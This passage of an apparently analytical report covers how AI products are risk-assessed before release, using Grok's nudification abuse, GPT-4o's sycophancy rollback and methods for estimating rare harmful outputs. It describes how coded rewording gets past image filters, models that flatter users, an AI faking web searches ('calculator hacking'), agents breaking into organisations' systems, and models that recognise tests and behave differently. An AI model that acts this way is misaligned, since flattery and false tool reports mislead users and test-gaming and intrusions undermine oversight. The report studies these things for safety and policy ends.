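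The assessors find foreseeable misuse by pairing each thing the feature does with each kind of person who might abuse it. This feature accepts any picture and any wording, keeps the face recognisable, and replies in public when used through the chatbot account. Likely abusers include former partners, classmates, blackmailers, people who harass women in public life, and others who join in because they find it funny. For each pair, the assessors write down what the person would ask for and how they would reword it after a refusal. An angry former partner might start with "remove her clothes", then try "put her in a bikini", then describe a transparent fabric.

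When the list of possible misuses is long, a misuse deserves full analysis if it has already happened with a similar product, needs little skill, or has an obvious motive. Using AI to undress people in photos meets all three conditions. "Nudifying" apps had existed for years. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, reviewed Grok in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which cites reporting that people were using the @Grok account this way by June or July 2025. A company in X's position could have found those requests in its own records.

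The people most affected may not be users. For example, a woman without an account may appear in a picture that her employer posted. She has never accepted the network's terms, cannot block the chatbot and may not learn that an edited version exists. Assessors therefore need to consult groups that work with victims of image abuse. The network also needs a way for people without an account to report a picture.

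Severity differs by type of image, so averaging would hide the worst cases. Any sexualised picture of a child gets the highest rating. A realistic nude of an identifiable adult comes close, because the person shown cannot get the copies back and viewers may believe it is real. One bikini picture may look mild, but a hundred of them under one woman's post amount to a campaign against her.

To estimate likelihood, suppose two million people try the feature in the first week and one in 200 asks it to undress someone. If those 10,000 people make four such requests each, the tool will receive 40,000. Without safeguards, it might fulfil three quarters of them and produce 30,000 images.

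This estimate can be far too low because the pictures spread. When the chatbot account posts an edited picture as a public reply, the woman's followers see it, and everyone who sees it learns that the tool will make such pictures and how to ask for them. The number of requests next week therefore depends on how visible this week's results are. An assessment that rates likelihood and spread separately will miss this effect.

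The network's terms already forbid sexual images of people who have not consented, but users can still request them. Its scanner compares uploads with digital fingerprints of abuse images that police or charities have previously identified, so it misses images the tool has just made. The UK government acknowledges the same gap in border officers' scans of travellers' phones in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

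Other tools analyse what a picture shows instead of matching it against known images. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom will require large platforms to detect previously unseen child abuse images in publicly shared content. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

The network can also remove pictures after a complaint, but by then people have seen them. Since June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has required platforms in Britain to have systems for taking down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report by the person shown or their representative. At the average rate that Conger and colleagues estimated, Grok's account would post at least 400,000 sexualised images of women in 48 hours.

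The existing controls are clearly not enough, so the company plans new safeguards and decides how to test each one.

| Planned safeguard | Test before launch | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Users can edit only pictures that they uploaded themselves | Try to edit other people's posts through the button and the chatbot account | Every attempt fails |
| The tool will not undress or sexualise real people | 2,000 requests using photographs of consenting adults, half of them plainly worded and half coded, in several languages | No plain request succeeds, and at most 1% of coded ones do |
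| The tool will not change the clothing of anyone who looks under 18 | Harmless requests, such as a different coat, using photographs that parents have supplied | Every attempt fails |
| A second filter checks the finished picture before the user sees it | Run the filter by itself on lawful pictures of consenting adults | It catches at least 95% of the sexualised pictures |
| Results stay private until the user shares them | Try the button and the chatbot account | Neither posts a result automatically |

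The testers also make 2,000 requests based on the list of intended uses. If the tool refuses more than, say, 3% of them, it is refusing too often and the company needs to refine the filters.

The first safeguard is weaker than it looks, because anyone can save a stranger's picture and upload it again. It still prevents people from altering the picture in a woman's post with one click, but the filters have to stop those who save and upload it first.

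Suppose the feature passes every test, and a quarter of the 40,000 expected requests use coded wording. If 1% of those 10,000 succeed, the residual risk is about 100 abusive images in the first week, but this estimate holds only while few people know about the misuse. If it becomes a trend, and twenty times as many people join in and share the phrases that work, so that 20% of coded requests succeed, the tool will produce 40,000 images. That is more than the company expected with no safeguards at all.

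The company should base its release decision on this difference. It could defend launching the button for users' own uploads, with private results and close monitoring. It would be much harder to defend letting the chatbot account edit photographs of real people in public threads, where each failure would encourage other users to try the same thing. The company should switch that function off before launch, even though users already have it and will complain.

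It should also write down beforehand when it will disable the rest. A member of staff must always be on duty with the authority to do this without asking an executive, including over Christmas. Any of these events would be enough:

- a confirmed sexualised picture of a child;
- a coded phrase that works and is circulating publicly;
- ten times the expected number of requests to undress people in a single day.

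The switch should block edits to pictures of people but still allow edits to landscapes and product photos, since staff will hesitate to use a switch that disables everything. The companies behind Grok say they had known of the abuse for 17 days when X announced its block on images of real people in revealing clothing.

### Testing for images that are illegal to make

The tests in the table never ask the tool to sexualise a picture of a child. Such a test would create an illegal image if the safeguard failed. In Britain, making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime even if AI generated it. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the UK government told Parliament that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test whether a model can produce such material, and that developers therefore cannot tell when their safeguards fail.

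Developers can work around part of this problem. If a tool is never supposed to change a child's clothing, testers can check that rule by requesting a new coat, without any risk of an abusive result. They can also disconnect the image generator and check whether the filter stops a request, although they would need legal advice first. Neither method shows what the model would produce if a request got through.

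The obstacle is real for images of children, but it explains little of the rest of the Grok episode. Most of the pictures showed women, and a company can test requests to undress adults using photos of volunteers who have consented.

In November 2025 the British government proposed letting technology firms and child-safety charities become "authorised testers", who could check models before release to curb AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery (BBC, *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*). The plan also covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. It is now section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026.

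That section only lets ministers create a legal defence for testers, through regulations that Parliament must approve. Ministers could then authorise particular testers, set conditions, charge fees and have testers fined for breaking the conditions. No such regulations appear to have been made by early December 2026, so a developer that ran the test would still be taking the legal risk.

The scheme would also be voluntary, so the companies that most need the test could decline to apply. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the scheme but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

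### An outside assessment of Grok

Common Sense Media's review shows how much outsiders can learn without access to a company's systems. Between November 2025 and January 2026, its testers used accounts for teenagers aged 13 to 17 on Grok's iPhone app, its website and the @Grok account on X. They tried free and paid versions and tested text, voice, images, video and the AI "companions", characters that users can befriend. In the app, they gave both true and false ages. They repeated tests with Kids Mode on and off, and avoided tricks for getting around safeguards, known as jailbreaks, that were too sophisticated for most teenagers.

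The website did not ask for the user's age, and the app accepted whatever age the user gave. Grok's responses were no more cautious when testers mentioned school or their teachers. Even with Kids Mode on, the image generator produced sexualised pictures. Good Rudi, a red panda and the only companion available to users who gave an age under 18, began answering in the voices of adult companions during long conversations and produced explicit sexual content.

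The @Grok account followed looser rules than the app. After X announced restrictions in mid-January, testers found that a free account could still produce revealing deepfakes fairly easily. Common Sense Media rated Grok "Unacceptable" overall and on seven of its eight principles, and "High" risk on the eighth, data use.

These results support the product view because testing the model in one setting could not have revealed that the same chatbot behaved differently on X and in the app. Testing with single prompts would also have missed what happened to Good Rudi. The methods were simple enough that xAI could have used them before launch.

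The review is less useful as a measurement. Its findings are mostly examples and descriptions such as "relatively easy", without the share of attempts that succeeded, so readers cannot use them to calculate a harm rate or compare Grok with another chatbot. The review relied on news reports for the scale of the deepfakes. The testers were also still working when the scandal broke, and by the end they knew what to look for. These limitations cast little doubt on the simplest findings, such as that the website does not ask users their age.

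### The objection that assessments become endless paperwork

An inquiry into everyone a product might affect has no obvious end, unlike a capability test, which ends with a score. Almost any feature on a large network could influence elections, mental health or children, and a company can fill a hundred pages with these possibilities without testing whether its tool will undress a volunteer in a photo. Critics therefore worry that the law produces documents more than safety, and X's three reports support that worry.

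Supporters of this view can cite *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act* (Marsh, 2024) on scope. Marsh, writing for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, ran activities with outside researchers based on real cases of possible systemic risk. Although the definition of systemic risk was vague, the researchers could still contribute possible cases, and many of their difficulties were practical rather than conceptual. This shows that people can recognise such risks, but not that they would agree on where an assessment should stop.

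Narrowing the assessment to a single feature helps more, because it then only has to cover what that feature changes, and Article 34 lets a platform match its effort to the severity and probability of each risk. The worked example above would fill a few pages. X's reports also failed by covering too little, which is why Vergnolle wants the Commission to clarify that platforms cannot leave out integrated services as they please.

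The objection that risk assessment is only paperwork is harder to answer. An assessment can change a decision only if some result would stop the release, but the Digital Services Act does not require platforms to set pass marks or conditions for switching a feature off. A platform can call a risk "low" and its controls "managed", and outsiders will struggle to prove it wrong until the harm occurs.

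British criminal law now gives companies a stronger reason to keep useful records. Since June 2026, it has been an offence to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, if a reasonable person would consider that to be its purpose. A company can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making such images without consent. Records of failed tests and the fixes that followed would support this defence, while a "low risk" rating alone would prove very little. Courts have not yet settled how far the offence applies to general photo editors.

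The EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is the best approach when regulators could enforce existing ones more vigorously. If X faces no serious consequences for leaving Grok out of three reports, other platforms will have little reason to make their own reports more thorough.

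## The view that release in stages teaches more than tests before launch

Capability tests and product assessments both require a developer to predict harm before anyone uses the product. Supporters of iterative deployment doubt that developers can do this well. They would release a system gradually, watch closely how people use it and correct mistakes fast, because real use reveals harms that nobody predicted.

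OpenAI is the best-known supporter of this view. Its early statement of the case, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far and called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than people.) The company hoped that releasing weaker systems first would keep it from having only one chance to get things right.

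The argument depends on AI progressing gradually. If a world-changing system arrived suddenly, experience with its weaker predecessors would teach little. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a series of steadily more useful systems, each of which prepares people for the next. In such a world, the company writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner. Those are reasons to release a product even if the developer learns nothing from it, but they should not count as evidence that the product is safe.

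Even when progress is steady, a company may not know how much more capable each new model is than the last. OpenAI, for example, had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

### From GPT-2 to the present

The approach goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released four versions, from smallest to largest. The first, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), came out in February, followed by one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November, nine months after the announcement.

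OpenAI used the time to watch online forums where people organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It also gave outside researchers access to the larger versions. A team at Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and one at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. On the forums, OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to lack the skills to carry out their ideas. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that state-backed groups would have been much harder to spot. Students at two universities had meanwhile replicated the model, which limited how much OpenAI could achieve by holding it back.

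People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about the lesson of GPT-2's release. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about the model "misplaced" but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment. OpenAI's safety statement goes further and attributes the original caution to an expectation of a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objects that the gradual release of GPT-2 already was iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. The 2019 account supports him, since the company used what it learned from the smaller versions to decide about the larger ones, and could call the worry misplaced only after those months of checking.

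OpenAI published GPT-2 for anyone to download, so it could delay the next version but could not withdraw one it had already released. ChatGPT, however, runs on the company's own servers, so OpenAI can return to an earlier version.

Altman's current position is more guarded than the slogan. In *Our principles* he favours caution under uncertainty, with limits loosened as evidence comes in, and says that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. At a New York Times conference in November 2026, he defended iterative deployment after OpenAI's agents had broken into several organisations' systems. He described the break-ins as lessons and argued that confronting reality is the only known way to make the technology safe, according to the Chinese report *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (凤凰网, 2026). The model in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased and unmonitored, so anything OpenAI learned from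 that breach did not come from gradual release and close monitoring. At the same conference, Altman called for more caution in the race between laboratories, according to *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026).

### What the release plan has to contain

If much of the learning happens after launch, the assessment has to include a plan for that period. The plan should state the size and order of the stages, what staff will monitor, and the harm rate at which they will stop the release. It should also state who can order a rollback, how quickly they can do it, and how user reports reach them.

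Take the photo editor from the previous section, limited to private edits of users' own uploads. With the same invented numbers, a release in three one-week stages might look like this:

| Stage | Users | Requests to undress someone | Expected abusive images | Images that stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult volunteers | 20,000 | 400 | 1 | 3 |
| One country | 200,000 | 4,000 | 10 | 21 |
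| Everyone | 2 million | 40,000 | 100 | 201 |

The company expects 0.25% of these requests to succeed and stops if more than 0.5% do. The shutdown conditions from the previous section also apply. Three images instead of one could be chance, and tests before launch have the same problem with rare failures. But stopping for a day to find out is a small disruption when only 20,000 people have the feature.

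Volunteers go first because they have agreed to take part and are likely to report problems. They may also be unusually well behaved, so a first week with few problems is limited evidence of how the public will use the system. A small, private stage also cannot show what happens when a misuse catches on with the public, so the limit on daily requests is still needed even if the first stage goes well.

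The harm rate is hard to measure because it depends on images the filters missed. Staff have to inspect a random sample of finished edits, and they also need complaints from outside. Every report of a sexualised picture, including those from people without an account, should go straight to the person on duty, not into the general support queue.

A quick response matters most once the misuse spreads. In the previous section's worst case, the tool produced 40,000 abusive images in a week, or about 240 an hour. If staff take two days to notice and another day to withdraw the feature, the tool will have produced about 17,000 images by then. If they do both within two hours, it will have produced fewer than 500. They can only be that quick if they have a working earlier version to restore and have practised restoring it.

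### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The fullest account of the episode is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

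OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. During reinforcement learning, the model's answers receive scores for qualities such as accuracy and safety. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

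The tests before launch mostly looked good. OpenAI tested the model on standard sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It then ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users given the new version seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

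OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because the numbers were good and the trial users had liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was the closest thing to a first stage, but it was badly suited to catching this problem because its measures included the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new training also used as a reward signal. A model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test whether or not its answers were good for them.

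After that small trial, OpenAI released the update to everyone in a rollout that began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT gave affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness to someone who feigned an eating disorder and asked for them.

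By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The episode lasted about five days, with roughly two between recognising the problem and finishing the rollback.

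OpenAI then changed its process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even when the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the review before release.
- Some updates first go to users who have volunteered for an "alpha" phase.
- Hands-on testing gets more weight in the final decision.
- The company announces small updates too, along with their known limitations.

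The software developer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first statement thin but compared the longer one to a good post-mortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025). The longer statement is unusually frank about the decision to launch, but it mentions no harm rate set in advance and does not identify who could order the rollback. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company followed a plan that weekend or improvised one. The statement also gives no estimate of how many people the update harmed.

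GPT-4o had received far more scrutiny before its first release. According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on it, and some had access for months. By 2025 OpenAI was reserving red-teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product. It expected the April update to be subtle and did not announce it.

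### Whether the flattery was an isolated failure

The training error looks isolated, since it came from a combination of changes in one update. But the flattering model passed OpenAI's ordinary review. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, did not formally treat a bad personality as a reason to stop a launch, and gave users' approval more weight than the experts' doubts. Another update that pleased users while harming them could have passed the same way. By the definitions at the start, the failure was systemic until OpenAI changed the process, even though it was a single episode.

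OpenAI released a sycophantic model after leaving out a workable safeguard and giving too little weight to the people who noticed something odd. This does not look like deliberate permissiveness, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. Limited capability is not a good explanation either, because the company already had a less flattering version and could have written a test.

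A supporter of iterative deployment could reply that correction is part of the process and that it worked here. OpenAI found a harm that its tests had missed, withdrew the update within days (much faster than xAI restricted Grok) and added the missing test. This is a fair defence of the company's response but a weaker one of the launch, because some of the evidence was available beforehand.

### Consent and harm that cannot be undone

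The people harmed in an early stage usually have not agreed to be part of it. ChatGPT's users could not have consented to the April update, since OpenAI had not told them about it. An alpha phase with volunteers solves this for users but not for a woman whose photograph a volunteer uploads. In a smaller stage, fewer people like her are harmed, but they still have no choice.

A rollback may also come too late. It stops a chatbot from flattering people, but it cannot reverse a decision someone made on the chatbot's advice, or recover a sexualised picture that others have copied. Sometimes the developer loses control of the model itself. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, intending to release the model's weights (its parameters) later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that someone leaked the weights after 12 days.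 The company could then no longer control the remaining stages of the release.

Brundage criticised the burden of proof in OpenAI's safety statement, which he said subtly favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If the main reason for staged release is that nobody can predict the harm, such evidence will rarely exist before launch, so the rule will nearly always favour launching.

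Altman responds that withholding a product also has downsides. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* that Altman would not severely restrict access to AI, even to prevent every scam and major hack, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with it. He also worries about people being denied control over their own future. He would accept "bounded risks" that developers understand, but not catastrophic ones.

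Delaying a release delays its benefits. Even the early versions of GPT-2 helped people correct their grammar and complete computer code, and those people had to wait for the better versions. But the person who gains from a photo editor is often not the person in the photograph, who may be harmed by it, so adding up benefits and harms does not settle whether the trade-off is fair.

Altman's answer is also in tension with the original case for iterative deployment, because a developer cannot claim to understand a risk that it expects to discover only through release. The developer then has to limit harm during the stage itself, through few users, close monitoring and a rollback that works. This is plausible for flattery but much less so for downloadable models or pictures that anyone can copy, which need stronger evidence before even a small release.

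### Where the three views agree

For the most severe risks, OpenAI sets capability limits in advance through its Preparedness Framework rather than relying on gradual release. In 2026 it confirmed that the framework remains the foundation for managing these risks. OpenAI says that an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. For models whose risks become unacceptable, the company has suggested limiting access to trusted users or releasing the model's outputs instead of the model.

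Developers that start from capability limits also expect to learn after launch. METR lists evaluation after deployment among the common elements of their policies. The product view also requires monitoring and a way to switch a feature off, because no assessor will think of every coded request.

The GPT-4o episode combined the approaches. Real use exposed the problem, and OpenAI then added a test before launch so that the next users would not have to discover it again. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much a developer must know before the first stage. The answer should depend on how many people that stage can hurt and whether the harm is reversible.

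xAI had an opportunity to learn in this way. Under iterative deployment, the requests to undress people that the @Grok account was receiving by the summer of 2025 should have led the company to fix the safeguards before it put an edit button on every picture in December.

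## Whether tests before launch can predict harm at scale

Whether testing before launch reveals a harm depends largely on how often the harm occurs. A few dozen attempts will expose a failure that happens half the time. A failure that happens once in 100,000 requests will probably not show up in 10,000 tests, but a service that handles millions of requests will produce it repeatedly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and receives a million queries a day. On average, it will give one harmful answer a day.

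### The rule of three

Suppose testers make *n* independent requests and none of them produces a harmful output. If the true harm rate is *p*, each request has a 1 − *p* chance of passing, so the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

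After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is therefore 0.03%. Suppose the tool then makes 4.6 million images for the public, which is realistic given how many Grok's account posted in nine days. At a harm rate of 0.03%, about 1,380 of them would be harmful. The true number could also be zero, and the test results are consistent with both. To bring the bound below one harmful image, the developer would need about 13.8 million clean tests, three times the number of images made for the public.

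| Harm rate | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing the failure | Harmful images among 4.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 460,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 460 |
| 1 in 200,000 | about 600,000 | 23 |
| 1 in 4.6 million | about 13.8 million | 1 |

Testing the dangerous requests directly makes the numbers much more manageable. The photo editor in the earlier example had to refuse all 1,000 plainly worded test requests to undress someone, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate for such requests at 0.3%. The company expected 30,000 of them in the first week, so up to 90 could still succeed. That would nearly double the 100 abusive images it expected from coded requests, but the company can at least state this risk and plan for it.

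### Failures that a few dozen tests would find

Developers cannot use the rule of three to excuse missing a common failure, because even a small test will probably find it. If a tool fulfils half of all plain requests to undress someone, the chance of missing the problem is about 3% with five tests and about one in a billion with 30. Thirty tests take an afternoon and a few consenting volunteers, and they will find the problem 96% of the time even if only one request in ten succeeds.

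A developer that says a failure was too rare to find should be able to show how many relevant tests it ran and what the results were. xAI would struggle to argue that Grok's failures were too rare to find, because Common Sense Media's testers easily produced revealing deepfakes with it.

### When test requests differ from real ones

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble what users will ask, but usually neither is true. Testers write the requests they can think of. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because what a frontier system can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the products around it.

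Even a small gap in the tests can make the bound wrong. Suppose all 10,000 tests pass, but one real request in 1,000 uses a phrase that no tester thought of, and that phrase produces a harmful image half the time. Over 4.6 million requests, it would produce about 2,300 harmful images, more than the supposed maximum of 1,380.

To measure how much wording matters, Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. They then estimated how likely each version was to get a harmful answer. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When the question was how xenophobic beliefs "can be most potently spread", the chance was 19%. This was the worst of the 25 rewrites, but real users will word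 the question in far more than 25 ways.

Google researchers found a similar problem with harmless questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that test the same skill with different names, wording or images. The researchers collected six answers to each question and calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

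The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they got all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of families on average. Comparing models on single tries also understates the gaps between them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The leading models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Repeating a question reveals the occasional errors, but testers have to vary the question to find the consistent ones, because among the 12 best models, most question families with any failure had it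 in only one of the four versions.

These figures probably overstate how unreliable the models are in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had already failed. Individual human raters also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right. The study measures correct answers rather than safe ones, but the same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Someone who wants an abusive picture needs only one success and can keep trying. If a filter stops 97% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 16 times has a 39% chance of getting through at least once.

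### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Repeated sampling can reveal a risk before it causes a visible failure. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request it refused once may still have, say, a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it for each request in a small test set and use the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set.

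The method relies on a regular pattern in those extremes: each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability tends to shrink by the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If that pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will produce a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who had seen no harmful answers in the small test would then know to expect some after launch.

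To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this accurate can help developers decide whether a problem needs attention, but a factor of ten in either direction is a wide margin for a release decision. They also did not study what happens when real requests differ from the test requests, and they note that adversaries may adapt to the model.

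Estimating such small probabilities takes a great many samples. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When they sampled one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

To avoid sampling on that scale, they alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a failure rate of about one in 10,000. However, it requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial systems.

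In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare failures in stages, using only the model's answers. They keep the requests that produced the worst tenth of the answers, generate similar ones, and repeat this twice more. This lets them reach behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 requests without making thousands of attempts, and in some cases 200 queries were enough. So far they have applied the method to answers that are far too long or repetitive, which mainly waste money rather than hurt people. Their requests also come from a mathematical procedure rather than from people, and they warn against reading the results as estimates of how common a behaviour will be in real use.

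These methods make rare failures easier to measure, but each result holds only for the kind of request tested. Red-teaming can find requests that no ordinary sample would contain, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

### Replaying real conversations

A company with an existing product can test a new model on requests from real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count instances of known kinds. After the launch, OpenAI applies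 the same graders to real conversations and compares the results with its forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered several models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about tool use, and fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates. They also compared the replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a launch. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

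The replay predicted exact rates less well. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test software and the live product, which OpenAI has since addressed.

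OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 4.6 million messages would still contain 23 failures. That many may be tolerable if the failures are misuses of a calculator, but not if they are sexualised pictures of children.

The replay also assumes that people will use the new product much as they used the old one. This is reasonable for an update to a chatbot, and a replay might well have exposed the flattery in the GPT-4o update if a grader had been checking for it. The assumption is much less reasonable for a new feature, such as an edit button on every picture. OpenAI's study also left out conversations with file attachments, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work for uploaded photographs.

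Outsiders rarely have such conversations to replay, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough for a rough independent check. Outsiders might have done better with Grok, because people addressed the @Grok account in public threads, where anyone could have collected their requests.

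### Models that recognise tests

A realistic request may still give a misleading result if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

Models' ability to tell tests from real conversations is well documented. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked them to tell the two apart. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Among each company's models, the newest did best. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests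 as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Much of the difference came from obvious clues such as exam-style questions, and replaying real conversations removes most of these clues.

Developers often monitor whether a model mentions being in a test, but a model that doesn't mention it may still recognize the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the share of tests in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

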